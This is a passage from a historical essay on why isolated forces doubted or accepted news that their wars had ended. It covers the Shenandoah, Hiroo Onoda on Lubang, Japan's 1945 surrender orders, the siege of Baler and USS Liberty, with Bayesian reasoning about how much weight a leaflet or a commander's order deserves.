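The Times had also asked how Waddell could expect notice of the Confederacy's fall from "an office which, if it were true, no longer existed". The writer meant this as a reproach, but the difficulty was real. In 1815 two working governments had sent out recall orders after ratifying the peace. In 1865 the Confederate armies surrendered one after another, Davis went to prison, and his government collapsed without issuing a general order to stop, leaving nobody with a clear duty to recall the Shenandoah.

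On 19 June, 71 days after Lee's surrender, Bulloch wrote to Waddell on the advice of James Mason, the Confederacy's diplomatic representative in England. William Seward, the American secretary of state, enclosed the letter in *Mr. Seward to Mr. Adams*. Bulloch described the surrenders and the arrest of Davis, then directed Waddell to stop all attacks on American ships and citizens. Waddell was to look after his men first, pay them off and help them get home. He could enter any port to disarm the ship. The officers should come to Europe or wait elsewhere, because most of them could not safely return home at once. Bulloch gave no firm instructions about the ship herself because he did not know where she was or what condition she was in.

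Mason had no way to reach the Pacific, so he asked the foreign secretary, Earl Russell, to send the letter through British consuls at Nagasaki, Shanghai and Hawaii. Russell agreed on 22 June, the day the Shenandoah's officers read their first newspapers, and offered to send it to British colonial and naval authorities as well. The letter never reached Waddell, who called at none of those three places. According to Emerging Civil War, Mason had expected this but wanted the attempt on record. The letter would have come too late for the whalers anyway, because Waddell made his last capture nine days after Bulloch wrote it. To save them, someone would have had to write in the spring, when Davis was still telling his forces to fight on.

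The British also changed the terms while the letter was in transit. In August, after reports that Waddell had kept attacking despite hearing of Lee's surrender, the Foreign Office suggested withdrawing the permission to disarm in British ports. On 7 September the Colonial Office told governors to detain the ship, by force if necessary, but still to give Waddell the letter from Bulloch. If Waddell had gone to Cape Town in late September, as some of his officers wanted, the governor might have given him a letter promising that he could disarm there and then seized his ship.

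Adams objected for a different reason. On 21 October he told Russell in a note that Britain had recognised Bulloch's authority over the Shenandoah by forwarding his order. He sent Washington a copy in a third *Mr. Adams to Mr. Seward*. Adams had complained about Bulloch for years, and the British had never prosecuted him. Adams accepted that Russell may have meant well. Sending a recall was still risky for an agent in Bulloch's position, because it was evidence that he had been in command.

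If the letter had arrived, Waddell could have checked fairly easily that it was genuine. Bulloch had given him his original orders, and the letter referred to another, from October 1864, that Waddell already had on board. Bulloch's brother Irvine was also the ship's sailing master. The letter did misdate Lee's surrender to 14 April, which might have puzzled anyone who had seen the newspapers.

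## Why did Hiroo Onoda reject the news for 29 years?

Hiroo Onoda said he dismissed every report that the war was over as an enemy trick, because the army had trained him to expect such tricks. The reports reached him through leaflets, newspapers, family photographs, radio broadcasts and his brother's loudspeaker appeals. Waddell had stopped the day a British captain gave him recent news, but Onoda fought on until his former commander read him an order to stop in March 1974. Several people who dealt with him later, including the ghostwriter of his memoir, did not believe he had been deceived for so long.

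### Orders with no end date

Onoda was 22 when he landed on Lubang, a small island about 90 miles southwest of Manila, in December 1944. He had spent that autumn at Futamata, a branch of the Nakano School, where the army taught intelligence work and guerrilla warfare. Onoda (1974) recalls in *Au nom du Japon*, the French edition of his memoir, that the commandant told 230 new officers they would learn secret warfare and should give up any hope of honours. They also studied propaganda, according to *Hiroo Onoda* (Irvine, 2023).

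Onoda's mission was to destroy Lubang's airfield and harbour pier before the Americans arrived. Officers who outranked him refused to let him, because they needed the airfield and pier to evacuate their men. American troops landed on 28 February 1945 and soon controlled the island. Onoda withdrew into the mountains with three soldiers, Shoichi Shimada, Kinshichi Kozuka and Yuichi Akatsu.

Onoda was "absolutely forbidden" to kill himself, according to the orders quoted in Mike Dash History's *Final straggler*. The orders said it might take three years or five, but "whatever happens, we'll come back for you". He was to keep leading as long as he had one soldier left, even if they had to live on coconuts. Irvine attributes these words to Major Yoshimi Taniguchi, while h2g2's *No Surrender for Hiroo Ononda* attributes them to the division commander. The archivist Langbart (2023), in *Onoda of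 the Jungle*, adds that the orders forbade him to surrender under any circumstances.

These orders told Onoda that his mission would end when someone came for him. They did not tell him what to do if Japan lost. *Japanese Army Stragglers and Memories of the War in Japan, 1950–1975* (Trefalt, 2003) notes that Japanese military training made no provision for retreat or defeat. The five years mentioned in his orders ran out around the end of 1949, but the promise to come for him "whatever happens" had no time limit, so he could keep waiting without disobeying his orders.

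### Seven kinds of news

| Date | What reached him | Why he rejected it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 1945 | A note from islanders: the war ended on 15 August, come down from the mountains | People were still shooting at his group |
| Late 1945 | Leaflets with a surrender order from General Yamashita, the Japanese commander in the Philippines | He found errors in them, and the wording implied that Japan had lost |
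| Early 1950s | Newspapers, and the sight of jets during the Korean War | The newspapers were "Yankee propaganda" and the jets a Japanese counter-offensive |
| 1952 | Letters and photographs from the men's families | He thought they were fakes |
| 1954 and 1959 | Search parties, including his elder brother Toshio | He thought the searchers were Japanese prisoners acting under duress |
| From 1965 | Broadcasts on a stolen transistor radio | The Americans were editing the programmes and sending them out again |
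| 1972 to 1973 | A six-month search by his family, veterans and troops | The police had just shot Kozuka, which he took as proof of war |

Irvine gives most of these reasons. According to Today I Found Out's *A Japanese Soldier Who Continued Fighting WWII*, Yamashita's leaflet described how the soldiers would be sent home in terms that made sense only if Japan had been defeated. Onoda and his men could not imagine defeat, so they concluded that the Allies had written the leaflet.

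The photographs did not convince Onoda. *One Japanese Soldier Continued to Fight for 30 Years After WWII* (2022) reports that his home town had been bombed and rebuilt, so the buildings in the pictures did not match his memory. He took the traces of the bombing as signs of a forgery.

Onoda also took good news about Japan as evidence that it had not surrendered. He had grown up with slogans about a hundred million Japanese dying for the empire, so he reasoned that if Japan had lost, all the Japanese would be dead and there would be no Japanese newspapers. He concluded that leaflets implying defeat were fake and that newspapers from a prosperous Japan showed it had not lost. He and Kozuka made up their own account of events, in which Japan had put Mao in charge of China as part of an East Asian league and Japanese headquarters was hiding messages to them in the material that search parties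 left behind.

By 1959, Onoda later admitted, the two men had so many fixed ideas that they could not understand anything that conflicted with them.

### The order he accepted

After Kozuka's death in October 1972, Onoda was alone. Searchers then used helicopters, leaflets, loudspeakers and an advertising balloon to try to reach him. At least two people called a Tokyo newspaper to suggest playing a recording of the Emperor saying the war was over. Onoda's 83-year-old father came to look for him, and in April 1973 he asked the government to stop the search.

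Norio Suzuki, a 24-year-old dropout, had told friends he was going to find a panda, a yeti or Onoda. He pitched his tent on Lubang on 15 February 1974, and five days later Onoda walked up to him with a rifle. Onoda wrote that he might have shot Suzuki if he had not been wearing thick woollen socks with his sandals, which no islander would do. Suzuki told him the war was over, and Onoda replied that for him it had not ended.

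Onoda and Suzuki talked for most of the night. Onoda would not eat Suzuki's canned food until Suzuki had eaten some. Onoda said he would surrender if Taniguchi gave him the order in person, so Suzuki went to find Taniguchi, who was by then a bookseller.

Onoda approached the meeting on 9 March as if it were an ambush. He watched the tent from a hill and waited for dusk, when he would still be able to recognise a face but could escape in the failing light. Then he walked into the open and heard a voice he knew from inside the tent. Taniguchi was changing his clothes and asked him to wait a minute. He came out in uniform and read an order in the name of the Fourteenth Area Army, which had not existed for decades. Onoda reproduces its three points:

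1. By imperial command, the Fourteenth Area Army had ceased all combat.
2. Headquarters relieved Onoda's unit, the Special Squadron, of all military duties.
3. Its members were to stop fighting at once and report to the nearest superior officer. If they could not find one, they were to contact American or Philippine forces and follow their instructions.

Onoda waited, sure that Taniguchi would come closer and whisper the real orders, which he could hardly give in front of Suzuki. Taniguchi folded the paper and said nothing. Onoda writes that he understood only then that Japan had lost the war, and he unloaded his rifle.

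The third point mattered as much as the first two, because it allowed a man whose orders forbade surrender to report to the enemy. When the Confederacy collapsed in 1865, nobody had a clear duty to recall Waddell, but in 1974 the Japanese government found a bookseller whom Onoda would still accept as speaking for the army, even though it had been dissolved.

### How much should a leaflet count?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows why one order could do what years of leaflets had not. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a soldier in the jungle thinks there is a 5% chance that the war is over, and then finds a leaflet announcing peace. If the war is over, he thinks the chance of such a leaflet appearing is 80%. If the war is still on, he puts it at 60%, because the enemy would like to lure him out. His new belief is

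(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.60) = 0.04 / 0.61 ≈ 7%

The numerator is the chance that the war is over and the leaflet appears. The denominator adds to this the chance that the war is still going on and the leaflet is an enemy lie. That second chance is much larger because the soldier was already so sure the war had not ended.

Now his own commander walks up and orders him to stop. Even in peacetime he might give this only a 50% chance, because the commander could be dead or nobody might bother to look for him. But to fake it, the enemy would have to capture the right officer and turn him, or find a double with the same face and voice. The soldier puts that at 0.1%:

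(0.066 × 0.50) / (0.066 × 0.50 + 0.934 × 0.001) ≈ 97%

A visit from the commander is far more convincing than a leaflet, even though it is less likely to happen if the war is over. The strength of evidence depends on how much likelier it is in peace than in war. A leaflet is only a third likelier in peace, while a visit is 500 times as likely. Even without a leaflet, the visit would have raised the soldier's confidence that the war was over from 5% to 96%.

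More leaflets would not persuade the soldier, because a single enemy trick could explain them all. The 60% is the chance that the enemy is running such a trick, and an enemy who prints one fake leaflet will print more. Once the first leaflet has appeared, a second is about as likely in war as in peace, so his belief that the war is over stays at 7% however many he finds. If each leaflet were independent evidence, ten would raise that belief to 48% and twenty to 94%.

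Training against deception makes this worse, because it teaches a soldier to think of ways the enemy could have produced what he sees. Onoda thought the search parties were prisoners acting under duress. If the soldier in the example suspected the same of his commander, and put the chance at 5% instead of 0.1%, the order would raise his confidence in the news only to 41%. Some of this suspicion is useful, since a soldier who believed every leaflet would be easy to capture, and an enemy could easily switch off a machine that obeyed any recall message.

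The same calculation makes Onoda's rejection of the radio harder to defend. Anyone with a printing press can fake a leaflet, but it is much harder to fake years of broadcasts and newspapers that agree with each other. Onoda recognised this himself. When Kozuka remarked on how good the Americans were at falsifying programmes, Onoda replied that one small mistake would expose the whole sham, and that he took his hat off to them. He should have concluded that the programmes were probably genuine. If the soldier gives an enemy a 1% chance of keeping up such a fake, and himself an 80% chance of hearing such broadcasts in peacetime, the radio alone raises his estimate of the probability that the war is over from 7% to 85%.

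His argument about newspapers also breaks the rule. If finding Japanese newspapers is evidence that Japan has not lost, then finding none must be evidence that it has. But a year without newspapers probably wouldn't have made Onoda start to worry that the war was over.

### The view from Lubang

Akatsu left the group in 1949 and surrendered to Philippine forces the following March. The others called him a deserter and became more careful. Philippine soldiers killed Shimada in May 1954. On 19 October 1972 Onoda and Kozuka set fire to a field near the village of Tilik to distract the farmers and search their bags for food. They usually counted on fifteen minutes before the police came, but this time the police arrived in five and shot Kozuka dead.

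Trefalt writes that the stragglers killed more than thirty islanders after 1945. Mike Dash History puts the toll at 30 dead and 100 wounded. Nobody seems to have published a full list of names, so the total is uncertain. Mia Stewart, a film-maker whose mother grew up on Lubang, told HistoryNet that she had at least six death certificates from the south of the island alone, based on police reports.

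One of the dead was her great-uncle Emilio Viaña, a farmer. He was having lunch in his sweet potato field with his two sons when a bullet hit him in the leg. The boys dragged him into thorn bushes and then rowed him towards help, but he bled to death. The sons had to support the family and never finished their education. HistoryNet dates the shooting to 8 March 1961, but *Mia's uncle bled to death* (Fulloon, 2022) gives 8 March 1951. In 1964 Pelagio Tagle, who had a six-year-old daughter, was resting in a hut beside a rice field when the stragglers came. The other workers ran. One of them returned to find Tagle beheaded and the fields on fire.

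Islanders called the stragglers the devils of the mountains. Women washed clothes in the river only in large groups, and people kept an early evening curfew. Farmers risked their lives by bringing in the harvest, and lost their income if they stayed at home. Some people remember the raids more mildly. In the Inquirer's *Hiroo Onoda* (2014), Gerry Villaflores, a guide on the trail to Onoda's caves, said the men had not been atrocious when they plundered. On the day Onoda surrendered, according to Stewart, the authorities had to hold back people who wanted to kill him.

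Onoda thought he was fighting a guerrilla war, and when he stole food or shot at farmers, he took the armed men who came after him as evidence of it. In 1945 he dismissed the first note because people were shooting at his group, and in 1972 he dismissed the searchers after the police killed Kozuka. If he had hidden quietly for a few months, he might have noticed that no one else on Lubang was fighting a war.

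Onoda's uncertainty about whether the war had ended could justify staying hidden, but not shooting a farmer who was eating lunch, which would have been a crime even in 1944, when the war was still going on.

### Did he know?

Onoda was following the news before Taniguchi told him that the war was over, so the usual story that he had no idea is at least too simple. On the night they met, Suzuki was surprised to see Onoda take a transistor radio out of his knapsack and talk knowledgeably about current events. Onoda also knew that Shoichi Yokoi, a Japanese soldier who had hidden on Guam for almost three decades, had come out in 1972. Yokoi had known for twenty years that the war was over but feared that his own army would execute him. If Onoda believed the reports about Yokoi, he knew that a holdout could go home to a warm welcome.

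The most damaging witness is Tsuda Shin, who spent three months with Onoda in 1974 and ghostwrote his memoir, then published his own book two years later retracting it. Tsuda says he repeatedly asked about the defeat and got explanations "full of contradictions", but kept writing, in a passage translated in *An Imaginary Hero*, a Searching for Onoda page for Stewart's documentary project. According to Hunt's *Domitable Myth*, Tsuda became convinced that Onoda had known the war was over and had enjoyed killing. Tsuda also reported that Onoda's count of his victims varied from at least 30 to more than 130. Tsuda's son has said that Onoda told him directly that he knew the war was over.

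Veterans of the Lubang garrison were also angry. About forty of them had held out until March 1946 and then surrendered because, as they remembered it, they realised the war was over. Onoda wrote that they gave up because they were hungry. When they confronted him at the launch of his memoir, the hotel staff threw them out. One of them pointed out that plenty of other Nakano graduates had surrendered at the proper time, and said Onoda must have been a terrible intelligence officer if he needed thirty years to work out that the war was over.

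These witnesses had reasons to be hostile. Onoda had insulted the veterans in print, and Tsuda felt guilty about the book he had written. A man who had spent decades explaining away the news would also be likely to contradict himself when he tried to remember how he did it. Onoda also lost his youth and two companions to this war, which is a lot to give up for a pretence. Trefalt told Fulloon that Onoda's training explained his behaviour, and she wondered whether a few soldiers together had kept up "a shared psychosis". But she also pointed to the newspapers and the radio, and found it very hard to imagine how the men could go on killing people despite all the evidence. Stewart believes that Onoda knew early on that the war was over, although she says that nobody can now prove it. He died in January 2014, shortly before she was due to interview him.

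According to Trefalt, Taniguchi had already joined the search for Onoda in 1972 and 1973. Onoda knew about the search parties and stayed hidden. He may not have known that Taniguchi was with them, and he had good reason not to go and look, because the police were so ready to shoot. But if he did know, something other than the lack of an order from Taniguchi had been keeping him in the jungle.

Onoda probably knew most of the facts about postwar Japan but interpreted them to fit his belief that his mission continued. As the years passed, he also had more to lose by giving up that belief. Irvine suggests that believing in the war spared him from facing the harm he had done. His first thoughts after hearing the order are consistent with this. He asked himself what Shimada and Kozuka had died for if the war had ended thirty years before.

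If Onoda was unwilling to stop rather than misled, he belongs with the troops at Poljana, who fought on for reasons of their own. In that case, an early promise of amnesty might have brought him in, or enough police might have caught him. His meeting with Taniguchi on 9 March is consistent with either explanation. He may have doubted the news and needed Taniguchi as proof, or he could have known for years and used Taniguchi as a way to stop without admitting that he had known.

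Whether Onoda believed he was still at war matters to the islanders because it determines whether his actions were a soldier's terrible mistake or decades of murder. President Ferdinand Marcos pardoned him at a ceremony in Manila two days after Taniguchi read the order. According to Damn Interesting, Marcos did so because the stragglers had believed they were at war. The Philippine authorities never investigated whether the stragglers had in fact believed this.

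## What makes an order to stop arrive and be believed?

Mike Dash History counts more than 120 Japanese stragglers who turned up on Pacific and Indonesian islands between 1947 and 1974, roughly one in 29,000 of the about 3.5 million servicemen Japan had overseas when it surrendered. Tokyo's recall of the others is the largest that has worked. Most of them stopped within weeks of the order, although they had learned the same contempt for surrender as Onoda and some were just as isolated.

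### How Tokyo recalled its armies

On 15 August 1945 Douglas MacArthur, the Allied supreme commander, knew that Japan had accepted the Allies' terms, but he had no channel for telling Tokyo how to stop the fighting. Military Review's *Surrender on the Air*, an official history from the US Army's Signal Corps, describes how his operators in Manila tried to open one. They called a Tokyo station that had carried commercial telegrams before the war. They also broke into Tokyo's exchanges with Geneva, Singapore and Stockholm, and a battleship in Manila Bay sent the call on the international distress frequency. One Tokyo operator who answered seems to have mistaken Manila for a Japanese station, because he started sending it coded traffic. Restoring the link took ten hours and forty minutes. By then the Americans had sent their message three times without getting a receipt, which the Signal Corps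 considered little better than sending no message.

At 16:00 on 16 August the Emperor ordered all his forces to cease hostilities. His government radioed MacArthur an estimate of how long the order would take to have full effect:

| Area | Expected time | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Japan proper | 48 hours | 18 August |
| China, Manchuria, Korea and most of South-East Asia | 6 days | 22 August |
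| Bougainville | 8 days | 24 August |
| New Guinea and the Philippines, local headquarters only | 12 days | 28 August |

Manila is much closer to Tokyo than Singapore is, but the Philippines needed twice as long because the Americans had broken up the Japanese army there and its communications. Tokyo could not predict when, or whether, the order would reach front-line troops in the Philippines and New Guinea.

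The Emperor had already addressed the nation by radio on 15 August. The night before, officers who opposed surrender had occupied the palace to find and destroy the recording of his speech, but they failed. He told his subjects that he had ordered the government to accept the Allied terms (*Imperial Rescript, August 14, 1945*, 1945, reprinted by "The World and Japan" Database). The speech was a poor recall order because he did not use the word "surrender" or tell soldiers what to do, and few listeners could have recognised his voice, since he had never spoken to them on the radio before. Even so, most local commanders who heard it began to arrange a surrender at once, according to *Japan's Surrender*, a chapter of the history compiled by MacArthur's staff.

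After the speech, the Emperor addressed a second edict to the army and navy on 17 August, which is in JACAR's archive file *End-of-War Settlement general matters* (1945). General Order No. 1 then gave the written instructions that the speech had lacked. The Americans drafted it, but Japan's Imperial General Headquarters issued it in its own name and "by direction of the Emperor". The text that President Truman sent MacArthur, in *Directive by President Truman to the Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers*, required Japanese commanders to cease hostilities at once, lay down their arms, stay where they were and surrender to commanders acting for the Allies. The Japanese commander for New Guinea and the neighbouring islands cited this order as his authority in the National Archives of Australia's *Instrument of Surrender of Japanese forces in New Guinea*. He could have dismissed the same words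 as propaganda if American planes had dropped them as a leaflet.

Members of the imperial family also flew to the commands in Manchuria, China and Saigon. They left Tokyo on 17 August in planes marked with red streamers four metres long, so that the Allies would not shoot them down. The generals knew them, so they could confirm that the order was not an enemy forgery. But they were probably sent mainly to make the generals obey. The army in China had about a million men, and its commander, Yasuji Okamura, had urged Tokyo to fight on. Evening Star's *Emperor Ensures Obedience* (1945), a New Zealand press report, gave obedience as the reason for the visits. By 22 August, Syonan Shimbun (1945), the Japanese newspaper in occupied Singapore, had printed a despatch from Nanking about humble obedience to both edicts.

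Soviet troops were still advancing in Manchuria, and Tokyo complained to MacArthur that this made the ceasefire order hard to carry out. Soldiers who are still under fire have good reason to doubt news of a ceasefire.

Scattered fighting continued in northern Luzon after American planes dropped leaflets reporting the Emperor's appeal, according to a wartime report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. General Yamashita was there with about 40,000 men, more than a third of them sick or wounded. On 26 August, ten days into Tokyo's estimate of twelve, he wrote to the Americans that he had received the ceasefire order and passed it on. But he had no authority to surrender until he was formally notified that Japan had signed in Tokyo. He came in to surrender on 2 September, the day of the signing. At least one of his generals had been waiting for word from him, and other commanders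 in the Philippines soon surrendered too. For another year, patrols kept finding men who had not heard the news.

### Holding fire and giving up weapons

Yamashita passed on an order to cease fire a week before he would surrender. A commander can sensibly ask for more proof before handing over his weapons than before ceasing fire, because he cannot undo the handover.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much more. Suppose that a commander counts needless fighting in peacetime as a loss of 1, and surrendering by mistake in wartime as a loss of 20. If *p* is his confidence that the war is over, he should surrender only when

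p × 1 > (1 − p) × 20, which means p > 20/21 ≈ 95%

If he holds fire but keeps his rifles and posts sentries, the harm from a mistake might be 1 instead of 20. He should then stop if he is more than 50% sure the order is genuine. A recall can therefore succeed on weaker evidence if he is asked to pause first and hand over his weapons only later.

Lettow-Vorbeck stopped fighting in East Africa in November 1918 on the word of his enemy. His men captured a British motorcyclist carrying a telegram from Jacob van Deventer, the British commander, that announced the armistice. Van Deventer wrote that he was ordering his own troops to stop unless attacked, and suggested that the Germans stay nearby so that messages could reach them. Lettow-Vorbeck had no German order, but he could resume fighting if the telegram was a lie. He later wrote that he had assumed the war must have ended well for Germany,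 or at least not badly. A British official told him that the German fleet had mutinied and the Kaiser had reportedly abdicated, but he did not believe it until months later. After the British told him what the armistice required of his force, he surrendered at Abercorn on 25 November with 155 Germans and nearly 1,200 African soldiers.

German submarine crews in 1945 got their order from Karl Dönitz, a man they all knew, over a radio network they used every day. Dönitz had led the submarine force before he succeeded Hitler as head of state. On 4 May he ordered the boats to stop attacking and return to base. After Germany's general surrender, the Allies told boats at sea by radio to surface, report their positions, fly a black or blue flag and sail to named ports.

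The usual totals are 156 boats surrendered and about 220 scuttled by their crews. They do not measure how well the recall worked at sea, because many of the surrendered boats and most of the scuttled ones were in port. U-2336 sank two merchant ships off Scotland on 7 May, apparently because her captain had not received the order sent three days earlier. A clearer signal might have stopped him. It would not have stopped the captain of U-977, who knew that Germany had surrendered, since he put 16 men who wanted to go home ashore in Norway. He then took the boat to Argentina and surrendered there on 17 August.

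### Who came to Saipan and Peleliu

After the Americans conquered Saipan in July 1944, Captain Sakae Oba went into the hills and gathered more than 350 soldiers and civilians around him. Yagi (2022) recounts in *The Fox of Saipan* that American marines once swept the island in a solid line to catch him. They found only a few people, mostly elderly or infirm, while some of Oba's soldiers hung from the edge of a cliff.

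On 27 November 1945 Major General Umahachi Amo, who had commanded the Japanese garrison on Pagan, another of the Mariana Islands, got an order through to Oba to surrender. The order came from Imperial General Headquarters, which had ceased to exist in September, but Oba did not object. The order Taniguchi read to Onoda in 1974 was likewise given in the name of an army that no longer existed. Four days after receiving his order, Oba marched out with his last 46 men under Japanese colours and handed over his sword. A photograph held by the U.S. Naval Institute shows the handover. The order let him surrender as a soldier, but he was also running out of food and had already told the civilians to give themselves up, so hunger might soon have forced him to surrender anyway.

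On Peleliu, in the Palau Islands, the Americans sent an officer of the same rank as Amo, but he failed to persuade the Japanese holdouts. Early in 1947 one Japanese seaman surrendered and reported that the others might be planning a last suicidal attack. The American commander moved about 35 dependents to safety and sent to Guam for reinforcements and for Rear Admiral Michio Sumikawa, who was there as a war crimes witness. According to the National Park Service's *Marines in World War II Commemorative Series*, Sumikawa drove along the roads near the caves and explained the situation through a loudspeaker, but nobody answered.

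Pacific Wrecks reports that for a second attempt on 31 March, the admiral brought his personal seal and photographs of himself to prove who he was, along with Japanese newspapers, copies of the surrender document and pictures of soldiers on their way home. These could show that he was an admiral, but not that he was speaking freely. A man hiding in a cave might reasonably wonder why a Japanese admiral was riding in an American jeep. Onoda later dismissed searchers on Lubang as prisoners acting under duress.

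In the end the seaman went back to the cave himself, with letters from the men's families and from former officers in the Palaus. On 21 April Lieutenant Yamaguchi led 26 soldiers out and bowed to the American commander in front of 80 marines in battle dress. The seaman's comrades had more reason to believe him than to believe the admiral, because they knew him and could see that he had surrendered and was still alive.

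The letters may have mattered less. Onoda rejected letters and photographs from his family five years later, and the admiral's visits may have made the men on Peleliu more receptive. So many messages arrived within a few weeks that nobody can be sure which of them worked.

### The newspaper at Baler

About fifty Spanish soldiers shut themselves in the church at Baler, on the east coast of Luzon, in the summer of 1898, and Filipino revolutionaries besieged them for eleven months. Spain stopped fighting the United States in August 1898 and signed a treaty ceding the Philippines that December. Lieutenant Saturnino Martín Cerezo, who took command when his captain died, refused to believe that the fighting had stopped or that Spain had ceded the islands.

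He later maintained that no news had reached him. But Aurora.ph, a site about the surrounding province, reports that Spanish friars, envoys from the Spanish command and the besiegers themselves all brought news. In January the Filipinos left copies of two of their own newspapers, but the garrison took the reports in them for lies meant to make it surrender.

El Faro de Ceuta recounts that Martín Cerezo used to recite Article 748 of the Spanish army's field regulations to himself. The article warned commanders that tricks are common in war. A commander who received a written order to give up his post was not to carry it out until he was certain it was authentic, if possible by sending someone he trusted to check. This rule protects a garrison from forged orders, but it also lets an officer delay obeying a genuine one for as long as he can find reasons to doubt it.

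On 28 May 1899 another Spanish officer came under a flag of truce. Martín Cerezo turned him away too, but the officer left some Madrid newspapers behind. Martín Cerezo thought these were also forgeries until he found a small item about a friend, a fellow officer. According to the Spanish American War Website, it announced the friend's coming wedding in Málaga and named the bride and her parents. In Martín Cerezo's own memoir, it announced only the friend's posting to Málaga, which he knew the friend had meant to ask for because his fiancée lived there.

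The memoir's version better explains why the paper convinced him. A well-informed forger might have known about the posting, but could not have known that this line, among hundreds, would mean something to the one officer in the church who had to be persuaded. He also found the line himself. If a messenger had pointed it out, he would have had a reason to suspect it.

El Faro de Ceuta attributes the surrender of 2 June to hunger, wounds and a lack of ammunition, and does not mention the newspaper that Martín Cerezo reread. He had been planning to break out into the forest, so he may well have been ready to look for a reason to stop. On 1 June he had two men shot for trying to desert, and they might have lived if he had reread the newspaper a day earlier.

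### Five messages to USS Liberty

The American intelligence ship Liberty was off the Sinai coast in June 1967, during the war between Israel and Egypt. The United States was not in the war, and nobody had to persuade the crew to believe an order. Their orders of 1 June allowed them within 12.5 nautical miles of Egypt and 6.5 of Israel, limits that became dangerous when Israel attacked Egypt on 5 June.

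On 7 June the Liberty came under the command of the Sixth Fleet. The fleet's commander had already told all his other ships and aircraft where to stay, but according to the Department of Defense, he did not apply that order to her. The department's *Chronology Events* shows that officers in Washington were worried that afternoon because she was 350 to 400 miles from the fleet's nearest ships. They asked the National Security Agency, which used the intelligence she gathered, whether moving her would hurt its work. The agency's staff left the decision to the military.

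The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, decided to move the USS Liberty. Their first order, late on 7 June, required the ship to stay at least 20 miles from Egypt and 15 from Israel. Encyc's *USS Liberty incident* gives the same distances. A second order, at 01:10 Greenwich time on 8 June, raised the minimum to 100 miles from both countries.

Such an order had to pass from Washington through the European Command, then the Navy's European headquarters in London, then the Sixth Fleet to reach the Liberty. The Joint Chiefs' staff tried to save time by telephoning London, but officers there waited for a written order. Washington also addressed copies directly to the ship, but a communications centre sent one to a naval station in the Philippines. The Sixth Fleet wrote its own order to the ship at 09:17, which was also late.

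The Joint Chiefs and commanders in Europe sent five messages to move the USS Liberty. None had reached the ship by noon Greenwich time, when Israeli aircraft and then torpedo boats attacked. Stroh (2009), in *Attack on the USS Liberty*, counts 34 Americans killed and 171 injured. Israel said its forces had mistaken the ship for an Egyptian one, an explanation many survivors have never accepted.

One other message did arrive just before the attack. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Attack on USS Liberty (AGTR-5)* notes that it directed the crew to act on an earlier order from the Joint Chiefs, the 100-mile order they had never received. If the message had stated the distance, the crew would have known where to go, but it would still have come too late, because the ship needed roughly five hours at about 17 knots to get that far out. The 100-mile order had left Washington nearly eleven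 hours before the attack, so the ship would have had enough time if someone had delivered it by about 07:00.

The officers in London had a defensible reason to wait, since a voice on the telephone is easy to fake or misunderstand. But obeying a mistaken order to sail away from a war does little harm. If the call had been false, the Liberty would have lost some hours of intelligence.

### What recurs, and what may be luck

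These cases are a bad sample. People remember Baler and Onoda because they were strange, and few people write about units that stopped as soon as they heard the news. People also tend to credit the last message before a surrender, even if something else caused it. Oba and Martín Cerezo, for example, were short of food by the time they believed the news. These cases can therefore only suggest conditions that help an order arrive and be believed, and show what happened where one was missing.

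It seems to help a great deal if the unit recognises who issued the order. General Order No. 1 worked because it came from Tokyo, even though Americans had written it. But Lettow-Vorbeck stopped without an order from his own side, and Sumikawa's rank did not persuade the men on Peleliu to stop. Recognition matters most when the order is to do something irreversible, and it helps less when the unit suspects that the enemy controls the person giving the order.

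MacArthur's operators lost most of a day because nobody had agreed a channel with Tokyo beforehand. Bulloch's letter to Waddell was easy to authenticate but never arrived, because it had to wait in ports where he did not call. The Liberty had an agreed channel, but it failed five times. Her commanders also needed the Signal Corps' rule about receipts. Without an acknowledgement from the ship, they should have assumed the message had not arrived and tried another route while there was still time.

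An enemy could have printed everything in the leaflets on Luzon and the Filipino newspapers at Baler. In 1974, when Indonesian soldiers went to fetch Teruo Nakamura, a straggler on the island of Morotai, they learned the Japanese national anthem and brought a picture of a geisha. An enemy could have done that too, but Nakamura, who was thin and terrified, came without resisting, so the weakness of the proof did not matter. Martín Cerezo's newspaper was much better proof because it happened to report a friend's posting, but a commander cannot plan for such an accident. A commander can instead agree on a password or a messenger with the unit before it leaves, and a digital signature serves a similar purpose for a machine.

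Clear instructions for what comes next are easier to provide, and leaving them out does harm even when everyone believes the message. Yamashita believed the order to cease fire, but he waited in the mountains with thousands of sick and wounded men because nobody had yet told him that he could surrender.

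## Can an enemy tell a late order from a deliberate breach?

An enemy usually can't tell a late order from a deliberate breach in the first hours, when it has to decide whether to shoot back. Historians can judge what Waddell's officers knew in June 1865 because three of them kept journals. But a government whose soldiers come under fire during a ceasefire has to judge from the attack, anything its intelligence services have overheard, and the other side's explanation, which may be a lie.

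This question arose in two recent ceasefires. In Gaza in October 2025, Hamas said it had lost contact with the fighters in the area where Israel reported an attack. In April 2026, Iran kept firing into the second day of a truce, and the explanation that its units had not heard about the truce came mainly from its enemies.

### Thirty-one commands

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and within weeks had killed dozens of senior commanders, but Iran went on launching missiles and drones. Iranian officials credited a doctrine called mosaic defence. *Mosaic Defence* (Mohan, 2026) traces it to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, when Saddam Hussein's army, which depended on Baghdad for its orders, collapsed in about 26 days. Two years later Mohammad Ali Jafari, a general in Iran's Revolutionary Guards, supervised a plan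 to prevent a similar collapse in Iran. The Guards, a force that exists alongside the regular army to protect the political system, later split into 31 provincial commands. Each reportedly has its own intelligence staff, supplies, missiles and drones, and the authority to act on general instructions without waiting for Tehran.

Analysts have compared mosaic defence to mission command, but it is also designed to work after headquarters has been destroyed. General instructions to hit back stay in force until someone cancels them, and there may be nobody left to do so. Mohan quotes the analyst Colin Clarke, who called the model a "double-edged sword" because Tehran would also find it harder to de-escalate.

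Nobody outside Iran knew how independent the commands were. Carvalho and Rego (2026), in *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command*, note that the system had not worked in the twelve-day war of June 2025, when Israeli strikes on commanders left posts vacant and Iran's salvos became disorganised. Mohan found no strong public evidence that Iran had ever rehearsed with all 31 commands cut off from Tehran. Robert Tollast, quoted in RUSI's *How Iran keeps firing missiles under bombardment* (2026), thought that missile crews might be using field telephones or even messengers, because an enemy would intercept radios and mobile phones. A messenger can also carry a recall order, so a unit that depends on one would still hear of a ceasefire, though perhaps hours late.

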